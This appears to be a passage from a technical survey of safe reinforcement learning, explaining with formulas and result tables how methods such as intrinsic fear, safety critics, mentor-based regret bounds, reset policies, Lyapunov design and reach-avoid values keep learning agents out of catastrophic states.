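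Unlike the Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0, this agent learns from failures before its first success, because they lower the estimated similarity between the lava and the goal. With a neural network, this drop also spreads to nearby states, so one failure may be enough to teach the agent to avoid a whole patch of lava. It probably won't help the agent avoid a different kind of hazard elsewhere. The agent also doesn't rate a pit it has fallen into as worse than an empty room, since the similarity of both falls towards 0. The pit is worse only because the agent can't continue from it, and standard contrastive learning leaves out this difference by ignoring the survival mass.

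### Marking a room as the opposite of the goal

Bastankhah and colleagues also tried using the mechanism for safety. For every state s in one room of the maze, they set the vector ψ(s) to −ψ(g), the negative of the vector for the goal g. The agent avoided the room during training and in later tests, and found other routes to the goal.

The room's similarity of −1 is lower than the 0 that searched states approach, so by the formula above, each step inside the room acts like a penalty of 1. As this penalty is finite, the agent may accept it to reach the goal sooner. Suppose crossing the room takes 10 steps, the states on the route around it have a similarity of 0, and the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives. With γ = 0.99, the agent would still cross the room if the route around it took 22 steps or more.

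The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The room was an ordinary part of the maze, so the result is about steering the agent and doesn't measure the rate of real failures. The designer also has to know which states are dangerous before training starts. The method is a neat way to pass on that knowledge without changing the reward, but the agent would still be attracted to any danger the designer missed.

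### Forgetting what was fatal

An agent may return to a catastrophic state even after entering it many times. In a paper first posted in 2016, Lipton and colleagues built a small game called Adventure Seeker to show how this happens. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves about 0.01 left or right, with some noise, and receives a reward equal to the position. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off and the episode ends. The right policy is to climb to a point near the top and hover there.

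A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, soon learned to do this. With more training, however, it came to always move right, over the edge. Once its stored experience no longer included falls, the remaining data showed only that moving right earned reward, so the agent had to fall again to relearn that falling is bad. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually kept failing at a constant rate.

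Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the fear radius. Half of its training examples come from a store of states that preceded catastrophes, and the agent never deletes anything from this store. The Q-network then trains towards

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

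In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, a radius of 5 sometimes failed because the fear network predicted danger too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. Replaying old catastrophes more often didn't improve on the ordinary DQN. The agent apparently needs a warning while it is still some steps away from a catastrophe.

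They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It reduced catastrophes in Asteroids. In Seaquest it raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same, perhaps because the agent could gain points by giving up lives. Freeway is the closest of the three to a pure goal-reaching task, since a chicken scores only by crossing a road. A car that hits the chicken sends it back to the start. The ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, so it had no successes to learn from. With intrinsic fear the agent learned to cross, which suggests that learning from failures can help an agent reach its goal as well as avoid catastrophes.

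Intrinsic fear prevents repeated catastrophes, but the agent needs some catastrophes to train the fear network. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove that need. A "parent" supplies a few short image sequences that lead to a fatal state. A network with an external memory compares the agent's recent views with these sequences and lowers its reward when they match. The agent learned to avoid fatal states and solve its task in Sidewalk, a simulated environment that ends the episode at a fatal state without any penalty. The threshold for a fear response must be chosen carefully, because changing it produced behaviour that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. They tested the method only in Sidewalk, and the parent must already know the danger.

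Agents can still forget safe behaviour when their task changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on sequences of tasks that later repeated. In one sequence, a robot arm had to do jobs such as turning a tap and pressing a button without tipping over a coffee mug. Under constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard safe method that limits expected cost, safety violations jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button. They jumped again when the button task repeated, although the rule about the mug had never changed.

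Another method tested, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. The table shows averages for the robot arm, with an ordinary algorithm, PPO, for comparison. Forgetting is the drop in success when the agent returns to a task, relative to how much it had learned.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Total safety cost |
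|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Safe EWC forgot little and spilled less, but mostly because it failed to do the tasks. Costs also varied so much that the standard deviations for PPO and CPO exceeded their averages. In a simpler test, where a running robot had to stay under a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs, Safe EWC beat CPO on reward, forgetting and cost. Another variant protected the weights behind low-cost behaviour but had no penalty in the reward. Its costs were nearly as high as those of plain PPO, so preserving old behaviour was not enough to make the robot safe.

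### Learning with fewer failures

An agent that has to experience failures to learn about them can still try to keep them rare. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume that the agent's only information about failure is a signal when one happens. They accept that this makes zero failures impossible and aim to keep the number low.

The agent trains a safety critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure, with an extra term that raises the estimate for actions the agent has little data on. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is lower when the previous batch of episodes had more failures. The method also limits how far each update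 can change the policy, because a critic trained on the old policy's data could be badly wrong about a very different policy.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each update is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here χ is the limit the designer sets, ζ is the sampling error, Δ is how much the critic overestimates risk, δ is the largest allowed change in the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies $\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}$ by 9,900 but Δ by only 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if updates are very small or the critic greatly overestimates risk.

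If the designer tightens χ at the right rate, the total number of failures grows with the square root of the amount of experience, so 100 times as much training leads to roughly 10 times as many failures.

In five simulated tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and it performed the tasks about as well or better. The tasks included steering through a maze with traps and pushing a block to a target without toppling it. Even with χ set to 0, the agents failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

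Another approach is to let the failures happen where they do no harm. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) first trains a safety critic in a separate phase, in which the agent must visit both safe and unsafe states, and then uses the critic while the agent learns a new task. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) apply this two-phase approach to goal-conditioned learning in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They reason that hikers can explore unknown country because they already know how not to fall, and that this knowledge doesn't depend on where they are going.

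In their pretraining phase, a safety policy practises returning to a calm region from all sorts of starting points in a simulator. In the exploration phase, a separate goal-conditioned policy learns with hindsight relabelling, while a switch decides which of the two policies acts. The switch estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to get back to the calm region, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes, and also checks how close the agent is to failure. (Learned reset policies, which return a robot to its starting state, rely on a similar idea.)

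The experiments used a cart that has to reach a target position while balancing a pole, and a drone that has to fly to a point. Both are unstable, so random actions or no action lead to a mistake, such as a fallen pole. The worst of the 12 cart runs had 27 mistakes, and the worst of the 9 drone runs had 7. Some runs had none. Each cart run lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 500 steps per episode, so even in the worst cart run no more than 2.7% of episodes ended in a mistake.

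The baseline, an ordinary goal-conditioned agent, made considerably more mistakes during training than the safer agent, although it ended with a higher success rate on the cart task, about 98% against 70%. A high final success rate therefore doesn't imply a safe training run. The safer agent reached fewer goals partly because some lay near the edge of the track, where the safety policy kept stopping the cart. With stricter switching, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few of its goals. On the drone task, the two methods had similar success rates.

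These counts cover only the exploration phase. The safety policy had already trained for at least 2 million steps in simulation, where failures weren't counted, and its quality largely determined the results. With one pretrained policy, the cart made no mistakes in three runs, while the worst had more than 25. All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, typically in situations it had rarely encountered in training. Both phases ran in simulators, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on a physical robot whose behaviour differs from the simulation.

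### Asking an adviser

An agent without a simulator could ask someone who knows the environment. Theoretical work on this idea starts from a result about agents that are certain to behave optimally in the long run in any environment that a computer could simulate. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become permanently out of such an agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

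Such an agent still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it with the best policy from its current situation, and no policy does better once the agent is trapped. The proof assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever. A goal state that gave full reward for as long as the agent stayed there would break this assumption, and the agent could stop exploring once it recognised that state. But Cohen and colleagues note that their conclusion holds for all existing agents of this kind even without the assumption. Their alternative agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to 0.

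Kosoy proves a result of this type with an explicit bound. On each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an adviser and watches what the adviser does. In every state, the adviser must avoid actions that lose value in the long run, which rules out entering traps, and must take the best long-term action with at least some minimum probability ε. The adviser can otherwise be quite poor. For example, an adviser that acts at random qualifies if no action is dangerous.

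The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves, one of which is true. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

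Regret is the difference between the expected return of the best policy and that of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that

$$\text{regret} \le C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where C is a constant and Ξ grows with the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, the cost of mistakes that the agent can recover from, and 1/ε. The regret approaches 0 as the agent plans further ahead, but slowly. To halve the bound, 1 − γ has to shrink by a factor of 16, which also roughly doubles the number of times the agent delegates. Ten times as many hypotheses make the bound more than 30 times larger.

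A regret bound can also limit the chance of catastrophe. In the example with actions a and b, an agent that falls into the trap by step n loses at least $\gamma^n$ of the best possible return, so the probability of falling in by then is at most the regret divided by $\gamma^n$. If n is the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), this limit is about 2.7 times the regret. Unlike a bound on the final policy, it covers catastrophes during learning as well as afterwards. But it is small only when the regret is small, and the theorem gives no value for C.

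Kosoy's proof also needs a finite number of states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) allows infinitely many, on the grounds that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice. Its agent starts with no knowledge of the environment. The agent asks a mentor for help when a state is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise assumes that what was right in a similar state is right in this one. Over time, its average regret per step and its rate of asking both approach 0. Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance.

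However, the regret bound weakens quickly as n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, increases. The bound on total regret over T steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

Being able to ask for help doesn't prevent catastrophe in every environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can learn to act alone if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that would be learnable if there were no danger.

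An adviser who never loses long-run value is also hard to find. If a disaster is already threatening and could strike on any step, every wasted step loses value, so the adviser must already know the best way to stop it. There would then be little reason to build the agent. However, a regret bound is still possible if the adviser loses value only at a limited rate while the disaster threatens and acts safely once the threat is over. The bound then also depends on how often disasters strike and how long the best policy takes to prevent one. Under suitable conditions, the agent almost always prevents a disaster that the adviser alone would almost certainly fail to prevent.

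## Using return to a safe state or steady progress to a goal as a safeguard

Kosoy's adviser has to know which actions lead into traps, and in a new environment there may be nobody who does. Some designers avoid this problem by using a goal instead of a list of dangers. Their agent may act freely as long as it can still return to where it started, or as long as every action brings it closer to its goal. Either condition is often easier to check than whether an action does harm, but neither is quite the same as avoiding harm.

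### A second policy that returns to the start

A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted the robot to do this itself, and to use what it learned about returning to avoid places it couldn't return from. Their agent has two policies. The forward policy does the task for the usual reward. The reset policy earns reward for reaching states like the starting one, such as standing upright near the origin. Training goes as follows:

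1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action, which estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards.
3. If the Q-value is below a threshold, $Q_{min}$, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the action, and the forward policy continues until its turn ends. The reset policy then tries to get back to the start.
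5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent asks a person for a "hard" reset.

If returning to the start earns a reward of 1 and ends the reset attempt, and rewards are not discounted, an action's Q-value is the probability of returning after taking it. The bound on catastrophe then applies with the start as the goal, so an action with a high Q-value carries little risk of an absorbing catastrophe.

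Suppose the robot in the lava gridworld could walk back out of the goal. Moving from the left column to the cell above the lava leaves it a 0.91 chance of returning to the start, while every move on the long route leaves it at least a 0.98 chance. With accurate estimates, a threshold of 0.95 on the chance of return blocks the short route and allows the long one. A threshold of 0.995 keeps the robot in the left column forever. Since the threshold applies to one action at a time, small risks can still add up over many trips.

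In a small gridworld with absorbing cells, raising the threshold $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task where a robot arm could knock a puck out of its workspace, raising the threshold to 80, on a scale from 0 to 100, reduced hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward. A simulated "cheetah" running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as it did with standard training and ended with a higher reward, perhaps because it spent less time stuck after jumping off.

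The number of hard resets does not measure the number of catastrophes, though. Standard training resets the environment after every episode, whether or not anything went wrong, so much of that last difference comes from avoiding routine resets. An agent can also lower the count by staying stuck for longer before it requests a hard reset. In the pushing task, allowing four return attempts instead of one reduced hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but also reduced reward somewhat. The comparisons between thresholds are better evidence that early aborts prevent irreversible mistakes.

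Early in training, the Q-values miss many dangerous states. The Q-value of a state the agent has never visited is a guess based on other states, and Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the agent has to visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it.

They reduced the problem by training 20 Q-networks from different random starting weights and aborting if any of them gave a value below the threshold. Networks trained this way tend to disagree about unfamiliar states, so the lowest value is a cautious estimate. With only one network, the agent failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many hard resets. But too much caution stops the agent from learning. In the gridworld, agents that used the lowest or the average value failed to solve the task at high thresholds, and only an agent that aborted when all the values were low explored efficiently. In the continuous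 tasks, the choice between these rules made little difference.

### Learning which moves can be undone

Later work has mostly changed how the agent finds out what is reversible. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent asks a person. Every state that follows an irreversible state in this set-up is also irreversible, so each run has at most one point where it changes from reversible to irreversible. The agent finds this point by binary search. It asks about the middle state of the run, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps needs about 17 answers.

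A classifier learns from these labels, and the agent requests a reset when the classifier's estimated probability that the current state is reversible falls below 0.5. The labels also determine where a failure penalty applies. The agent values any action that leads to an irreversible state as if it would earn slightly less than the worst possible reward on every step forever.

In simulation, the method needed 80 resets for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, about one every 25,000 steps. *Leave no Trace* needed many more. In a maze with trenches that the agent could fall into but not leave, the method needed 3,260 answers to label 200,000 states.

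The agent still enters irreversible states while it explores. In the maze, it even takes random actions once it estimates that it is in a trench, because they expose it to a wider range of irreversible states. It learned less efficiently without these random actions. They are reasonable in a simulated trench, but would be dangerous in a chemical plant that was already out of control.

Other methods need no labels. Reversibility-Aware Exploration, which Xie and colleagues used for comparison, learns which of two states usually comes first. If A almost always comes before B, the method treats the move from A to B as hard to reverse. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, object that an agent with fixed habits may never go back even where it could, so the method can mistake a reversible move for an irreversible one.

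Their own method records how often the agent returns to a state within K steps of taking a given action there, and penalises actions with a low rate of return. This rate still measures the agent's habits. They also added a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state if a move turns out much worse than expected.

One test used CliffWalking, a grid where stepping off a cliff loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start. Ordinary Q-learning fell 2.21 times per episode, while the full method, which includes rollback and a reversibility penalty, fell 0.004 times. Rollback alone did equally well, but the penalty alone led to 2.38 falls per episode, 7.7% more than ordinary Q-learning. The penalty may have been misleading because an agent making progress towards the goal doesn't go back, so good moves look irreversible, while a fall looks reversible because it returns the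 agent to the start.

Even rollback's success depends partly on how falls are counted. The full method averaged 3.4 rollbacks per episode, and its average score was about −180 over 183 steps, with a 1-point penalty per step. The agent therefore can't have been losing 100 points for each fall it undid, and much of the 99.8% reduction may come from falls it reversed rather than avoided. Rollback also requires a way to restore the previous state, which is possible in a simulator or a program with saved checkpoints but not for a robot that has dropped a glass.

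### Allowing only actions that make progress

A stricter approach is to remove every action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took this idea from control engineering. A Lyapunov function is a number that falls as a system moves towards rest, like the energy of a ball rolling to a halt. Perkins and Barto design the agent's actions so that every action lowers a Lyapunov function. The learning algorithm can then choose among them in any way, even at random.

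Let T be the target set and L a function that is positive for every state outside T. Suppose there is a fixed number Δ > 0 such that, for every state s outside T, every permitted action and every possible next state s′, either s′ is in T or

$$L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta.$$

Then from any state s outside T, the system enters T within $\lceil L(s)/\Delta \rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the system stayed outside T for that many steps, L would fall to 0 or below, but L is positive everywhere outside T.

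For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor, x metres from a charging dock at the far end, and its target is to be within 1 metre of the dock. It can move 1, 2 or 3 metres towards the dock, and each move may overshoot or undershoot by up to 0.5 metres. With L(x) = x, every move lowers L by at least 0.5 or reaches the target, so a robot that starts 10 metres away arrives within 20 moves. The robot can learn which moves save time or battery power, and no mistake it makes while learning can stop it from arriving. If the designer also allowed moves away from the dock, arrival would no longer be guaranteed.

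The condition also keeps L from rising above its starting value on the way to the target, so the robot can't reach a stairwell 12 metres from the dock. More generally, if L is higher at every hazard than anywhere the agent starts, the agent can't enter a hazard before it reaches the target. But a puddle of acid 5 metres from the dock lies on the robot's route. If the acid damages the robot without stopping it, all the conditions of the theorem still hold, and the robot is certain to go through the acid.

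In a random environment, L may not fall on every step. A second theorem covers this case if L has an upper limit U. On each step, the agent must choose, with probability at least q, an action that has at least a probability p of lowering L by Δ or reaching the target. The agent then reaches the target with probability 1, because it will eventually have enough good steps in a row, but this can take a long time. With p = 0.9, q = 1 and 20 good steps needed, the guaranteed chance of arrival within 100 steps is only 48%. Neither theorem can apply to the whole lava gridworld, because no action leads out of the lava.

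Perkins and Barto tested the idea on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy to rise to the top. They set L to 2 minus the pendulum's energy, since a pendulum with an energy of exactly 2 will rise to the top and settle there with the motor off. They trained agents with different sets of actions, using 25 training runs for each set.

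| Actions available | Success in first 10 tests | Average time in last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same two, plus a constant push either way | 96.0% | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant pushes, plus a rule for balancing near the top | 50.4% | 18.7 s | Timed out |

Only the fully restricted agent got the pendulum up in every trial, including during learning. It was also the slowest in the end, because the fastest strategies sometimes involve pushing against the swing to turn the pendulum round sooner, which briefly lowers its energy.

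Safety followed a different pattern from the success results in the table. Perkins and Barto treat an energy above 2 as potentially dangerous because the pendulum could swing fast enough to cause damage. In the first three set-ups, the motor stopped adding energy at 2, so the pendulum stayed within the limit even in tests where it never reached the top. Restricting the agent to energy-raising actions made it reach the top reliably, but wasn't needed to keep the energy within the limit.

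### Falling back on a policy that reaches the goal

A Lyapunov function can be hard to find, but engineers often have a simple controller that reaches the goal, though not very efficiently. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) uses such a controller as a fallback for a learner. It requires the fallback to reach the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − η.

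The learner has a critic that estimates the value of each state. On every step, the algorithm tries to update the critic so that the current state's value exceeds the value at the last successful update by at least a fixed margin. The new value must also stay between set limits. If the update succeeds, the learner acts. Otherwise the critic keeps its old weights and the fallback acts. The learner also gets extra turns with a probability that shrinks on every step.

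The learner can't stay in control forever. In this design the critic's values never exceed 0, so if the first value is −50 and the margin is 0.5, the critic can improve at most 100 times. The random extra turns also end with probability 1. The fallback then acts alone and reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η from wherever the learner has left the system. The combined agent therefore has the same guarantee as the fallback, however badly the learner performs.

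The theorem applies only to environments without an absorbing catastrophe, because the fallback must be able to reach the goal from every state, and no policy can do that from an absorbing catastrophe. It therefore doesn't show that the probability of such a catastrophe is at most η. In the lava gridworld, a fallback that takes the long route can't help if the learner has already stepped into the lava. The guarantee also places little limit on what the learner does first. According to a related study, *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024), a small enough margin lets the learner try any finite sequence of actions without interruption, if the critic is flexible enough.

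Osinenko and colleagues compared their agent with six standard algorithms in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a pair of water tanks and several robots, using 10 random seeds each. Their agent learned much faster and ended with a similar or higher reward, even though the researchers had tried to pretrain the other algorithms to match the fallback's performance. In a pole-balancing task, it came close to the best performance in well under 20,000 steps, while an algorithm called SAC took about 80,000. The experiments measured reward rather than harm. For the pole task, the researchers also removed the usual rule that an episode ends when the pole falls, so the agent could recover from a fall.

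*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) applies the same switching rule to a trained policy, with the critic fixed. In one of the paper's four simulated tasks, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, with a contaminated zone in the way. The fallback steers straight for the opening, regardless of the zone. The table shows results over 100 trials, with the wrapper in the setting its designers recommend.

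| Controller | Reached the goal | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 100% | −660 |
| Poorly trained policy alone | 5% | −5,824 |
| Poorly trained policy with wrapper | 100% | −1,889 |
| Well-trained policy alone | 100% | −539 |
| Well-trained policy with wrapper | 100% | −498 |

The wrapper got the poorly trained policy to the goal, but returns ranged from −498 to −1,889 at the same 100% success rate. The return includes a penalty of 5 for every step in the contaminated zone, but also penalties for distance and speed, so it doesn't show exactly how long the vehicle spent there. The success rate shows even less, and Malaniya and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of how often the vehicle broke a safety constraint.

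Their other tests confirm that the success comes mostly from the fallback. It chose about 83% of the actions even when the wrapped policy in the table was well trained. In a more cautious setting, the success rate stayed at 100% in all four tasks when random noise was added to the critic, even with a standard deviation up to 200 times the margin. In settings that gave the learner more turns, success with the poorly trained underwater policy fell as low as 10%, because the fallback took over too late to reach the goal within the time limit. The theorem still held, since it guarantees only that the goal is reached eventually.

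### Harmless dead ends and harmful round trips

A return test can block actions that do no harm. Eysenbach and colleagues built a gridworld with two equally good goals, one of which the agent couldn't leave. The reset policy kept the agent away from that goal, although entering it would have completed the task. Many useful jobs, such as cutting wood or delivering a parcel, are also irreversible, and an agent that had to be able to undo its work could never finish them. In the maze with trenches, the classifier marked nearly everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including open areas that the agent could easily leave. This helped the agent by narrowing its search, but would hinder it if the goal moved.

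Return tests also treat all irreversible states alike. Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, though each requires one hard reset. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty.

The opposite error, allowing a harmful action because the agent can still return, is more dangerous. A fall in CliffWalking ends with the agent back at the start, so a test that looked only at whether it got back would count the fall as a success. A robot that breaks a vase and drives home also passes if the test checks only the robot's position. If the test includes the vase, the robot fails, and it can learn to avoid the vase. No test of this kind can detect harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as frightening a passer-by. (Some penalties for side effects also rely on which states remain reachable.)

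Each method also needs somebody to supply knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

| Method | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|
| *Leave no Trace* | A reward for getting back to the start, a test of whether the agent has done so, and a task that the agent can undo |
| Labels from a person | Correct answers about which states are reversible, and resets on request |
| Rollback | A way to restore the previous state |
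| Lyapunov design | A suitable function, and actions that always lower it |
| Fallback policy | A controller that reaches the goal from every state the learner might enter |

These methods are attractive mainly because none of these entries is a list of harmful states. But a designer who wants protection from harms that the agent can recover from must add one, for example by making a Lyapunov function high around each hazard. A failure penalty needs the same list, but a restriction on the agent's actions works from the first step.

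## Adding an explicit requirement to avoid danger

A designer who has a list of dangerous states can require the agent to avoid them as well as reach the goal. This adds little when nothing is random and the agent can never leave a dangerous state, because a fully trained agent will already avoid those states in order to reach the goal. The requirement matters more when the agent can pass through a dangerous state and still reach the goal, when danger remains after it reaches the goal, or while it is still learning.

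An agent can often satisfy an avoidance requirement by doing nothing useful. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a 20-by-20 grid in which an agent has to cross a narrow, slippery bridge to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1, and entering an unsafe state ends the episode with 0. Because the agent can slip off the bridge, the policy with the lowest risk does not have the highest expected reward. Researchers therefore try to combine low risk with high reward.

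### Scoring a run by its best and worst moments

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large enough gain can make up for a moment of danger. A reach-avoid value rules out this trade. The designer picks a function r that is positive only at the goal, and a function q that is positive everywhere except in a hazard. A run then gets the score

$$\max_t \min\left\{r(s_t),\ \min_{\tau \le t} q(s_\tau)\right\}.$$

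For each time t, the score takes the lowest of the current r and all the values of q so far, and then keeps the best time. It is positive exactly when the agent reaches the goal without having entered a hazard. The reach-avoid value V(s) is the best score available from state s. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, start from the known recursion for this value. If nothing is random and action a leads from s to f(s, a), then

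$$V(s) = \min\left\{\max\left\{\max_a V(f(s,a)),\ r(s)\right\},\ q(s)\right\}.$$

For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal either through a puddle of acid or along a dry path, and that it stays at the goal once it arrives.

| State | r | q | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 1 | min{max{1, 1}, 1} = 1 |
| Dry path | −1 | 1 | min{max{1, −1}, 1} = 1 |
| Puddle | −1 | −1 | min{max{1, −1}, −1} = −1 |
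| Start | −1 | 1 | min{max{1, −1}, 1} = 1 |

The robot takes the dry path because that path has a value of 1 and the puddle has a value of −1. Without q, both routes would have a value of 1. If the acid destroyed the robot, the puddle would have a value of −1 even without q, so the avoidance requirement would change nothing. If something blocked the dry path, the start would have a value of −1, and no increase in r at the goal could make that value positive.

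This recursion has the same problem with loops as the one for goal probability, so learning algorithms use a discounted version. It sets V(s) to a weighted average of the right-hand side above, with weight γ, and the lower of r(s) and q(s), with weight 1 − γ.

With the numbers in the table, a goal n dry steps away now has a value of $2\gamma^n - 1$. At γ = 0.99, this is negative from 69 steps onwards, so a negative value no longer means that the task is impossible. The robot still picks the right route, because the puddle's value stays at −1 and a dry path of any length is worth more. A failure penalty, by contrast, would have to be large enough to outweigh the time saved by crossing the puddle.

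### Staying safe after arrival

The reach-avoid score ignores everything that happens after the agent arrives. If the goal were on a slope and the robot always rolled back into the acid, the start would still have a value of 1. Sharpless and colleagues therefore study a stricter score, which they call reach-always-avoid:

$$\min\left\{\max_t r(s_t),\ \min_t q(s_t)\right\}.$$

It is positive only if the agent reaches the goal at some time and never enters a hazard, before or after.

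They prove that solving two simpler problems is enough to find the best such score. The first ignores the goal and computes $V_A(s)$, the highest minimum q that an agent starting in s can achieve. The second is an ordinary reach-avoid problem with r(s) replaced by $\min\{r(s), V_A(s)\}$, so a goal state counts only if the agent can stay out of danger forever from there. On the slope, $V_A$ is −1 at the goal, so the start's value drops to −1. If the robot has brakes that hold, $V_A$ is 1 and the start's value stays at 1.

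Checking separately that the agent can reach the goal and that it can stay safe would not be enough, because it may be unable to do both. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of someone who could hit a piñata, or could avoid hitting the friend holding it, but not both. The policy also needs some memory, because the right action in a given position can differ before and after the agent reaches the goal. Sharpless and colleagues' agent tracks the best r and the worst q so far.

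In a small demonstration, an agent drifts steadily upwards and can only steer left or right. The goal is directly below an obstacle. Agents trained on the reach-avoid value sometimes entered parts of the goal from which they could no longer steer round the obstacle, a case of unsustainable goal reaching. With the stricter score, the agent learned to enter the goal where it could still steer round the obstacle. Both agents had the same information about hazards, so the difference comes from requiring the agent to keep avoiding danger after it reaches the goal.

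For harder tasks, Sharpless and colleagues built the algorithm DOHJ-PPO. It trains one policy only to avoid hazards, which gives an estimate of $V_A$, and a second policy uses this estimate to learn the whole task. The avoidance policy is trained starting from states that the second policy visits, because otherwise it might learn to be safe somewhere far from the goal. Without this link, the algorithm did no better than a standard constrained method.

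The four test environments included an F-16 that has to fly through a target zone and then turn before it hits a wall, and a simulated cheetah that has to jump one obstacle to reach its target and then avoid another just past it. In 1,000 runs of each task, DOHJ-PPO always ranked first or second by the share of runs that met both requirements. Nearly all the algorithms often met at least one requirement, which is easy because a robot that stands still may avoid every hazard.

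The proof assumes that nothing is random. The researchers also tested the methods with noise added to the cheetah's motion. DOHJ-PPO beat the next best method by 8% to 22% when the noise was moderate or lower, but all the methods did equally badly at the highest level.

### A minimum probability of arriving safely

When outcomes are random, a designer usually wants to know how often a run will go wrong, and an average of best and worst moments doesn't give this frequency. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with the probability directly. A run succeeds if the agent reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state. The method looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that succeed with probability at least p. For example, a warehouse vehicle might have to reach its dock without hitting a worker in at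 least 99% of runs, using as little battery power as possible. If no policy can meet the threshold, the agent tries to raise its chance of success instead.

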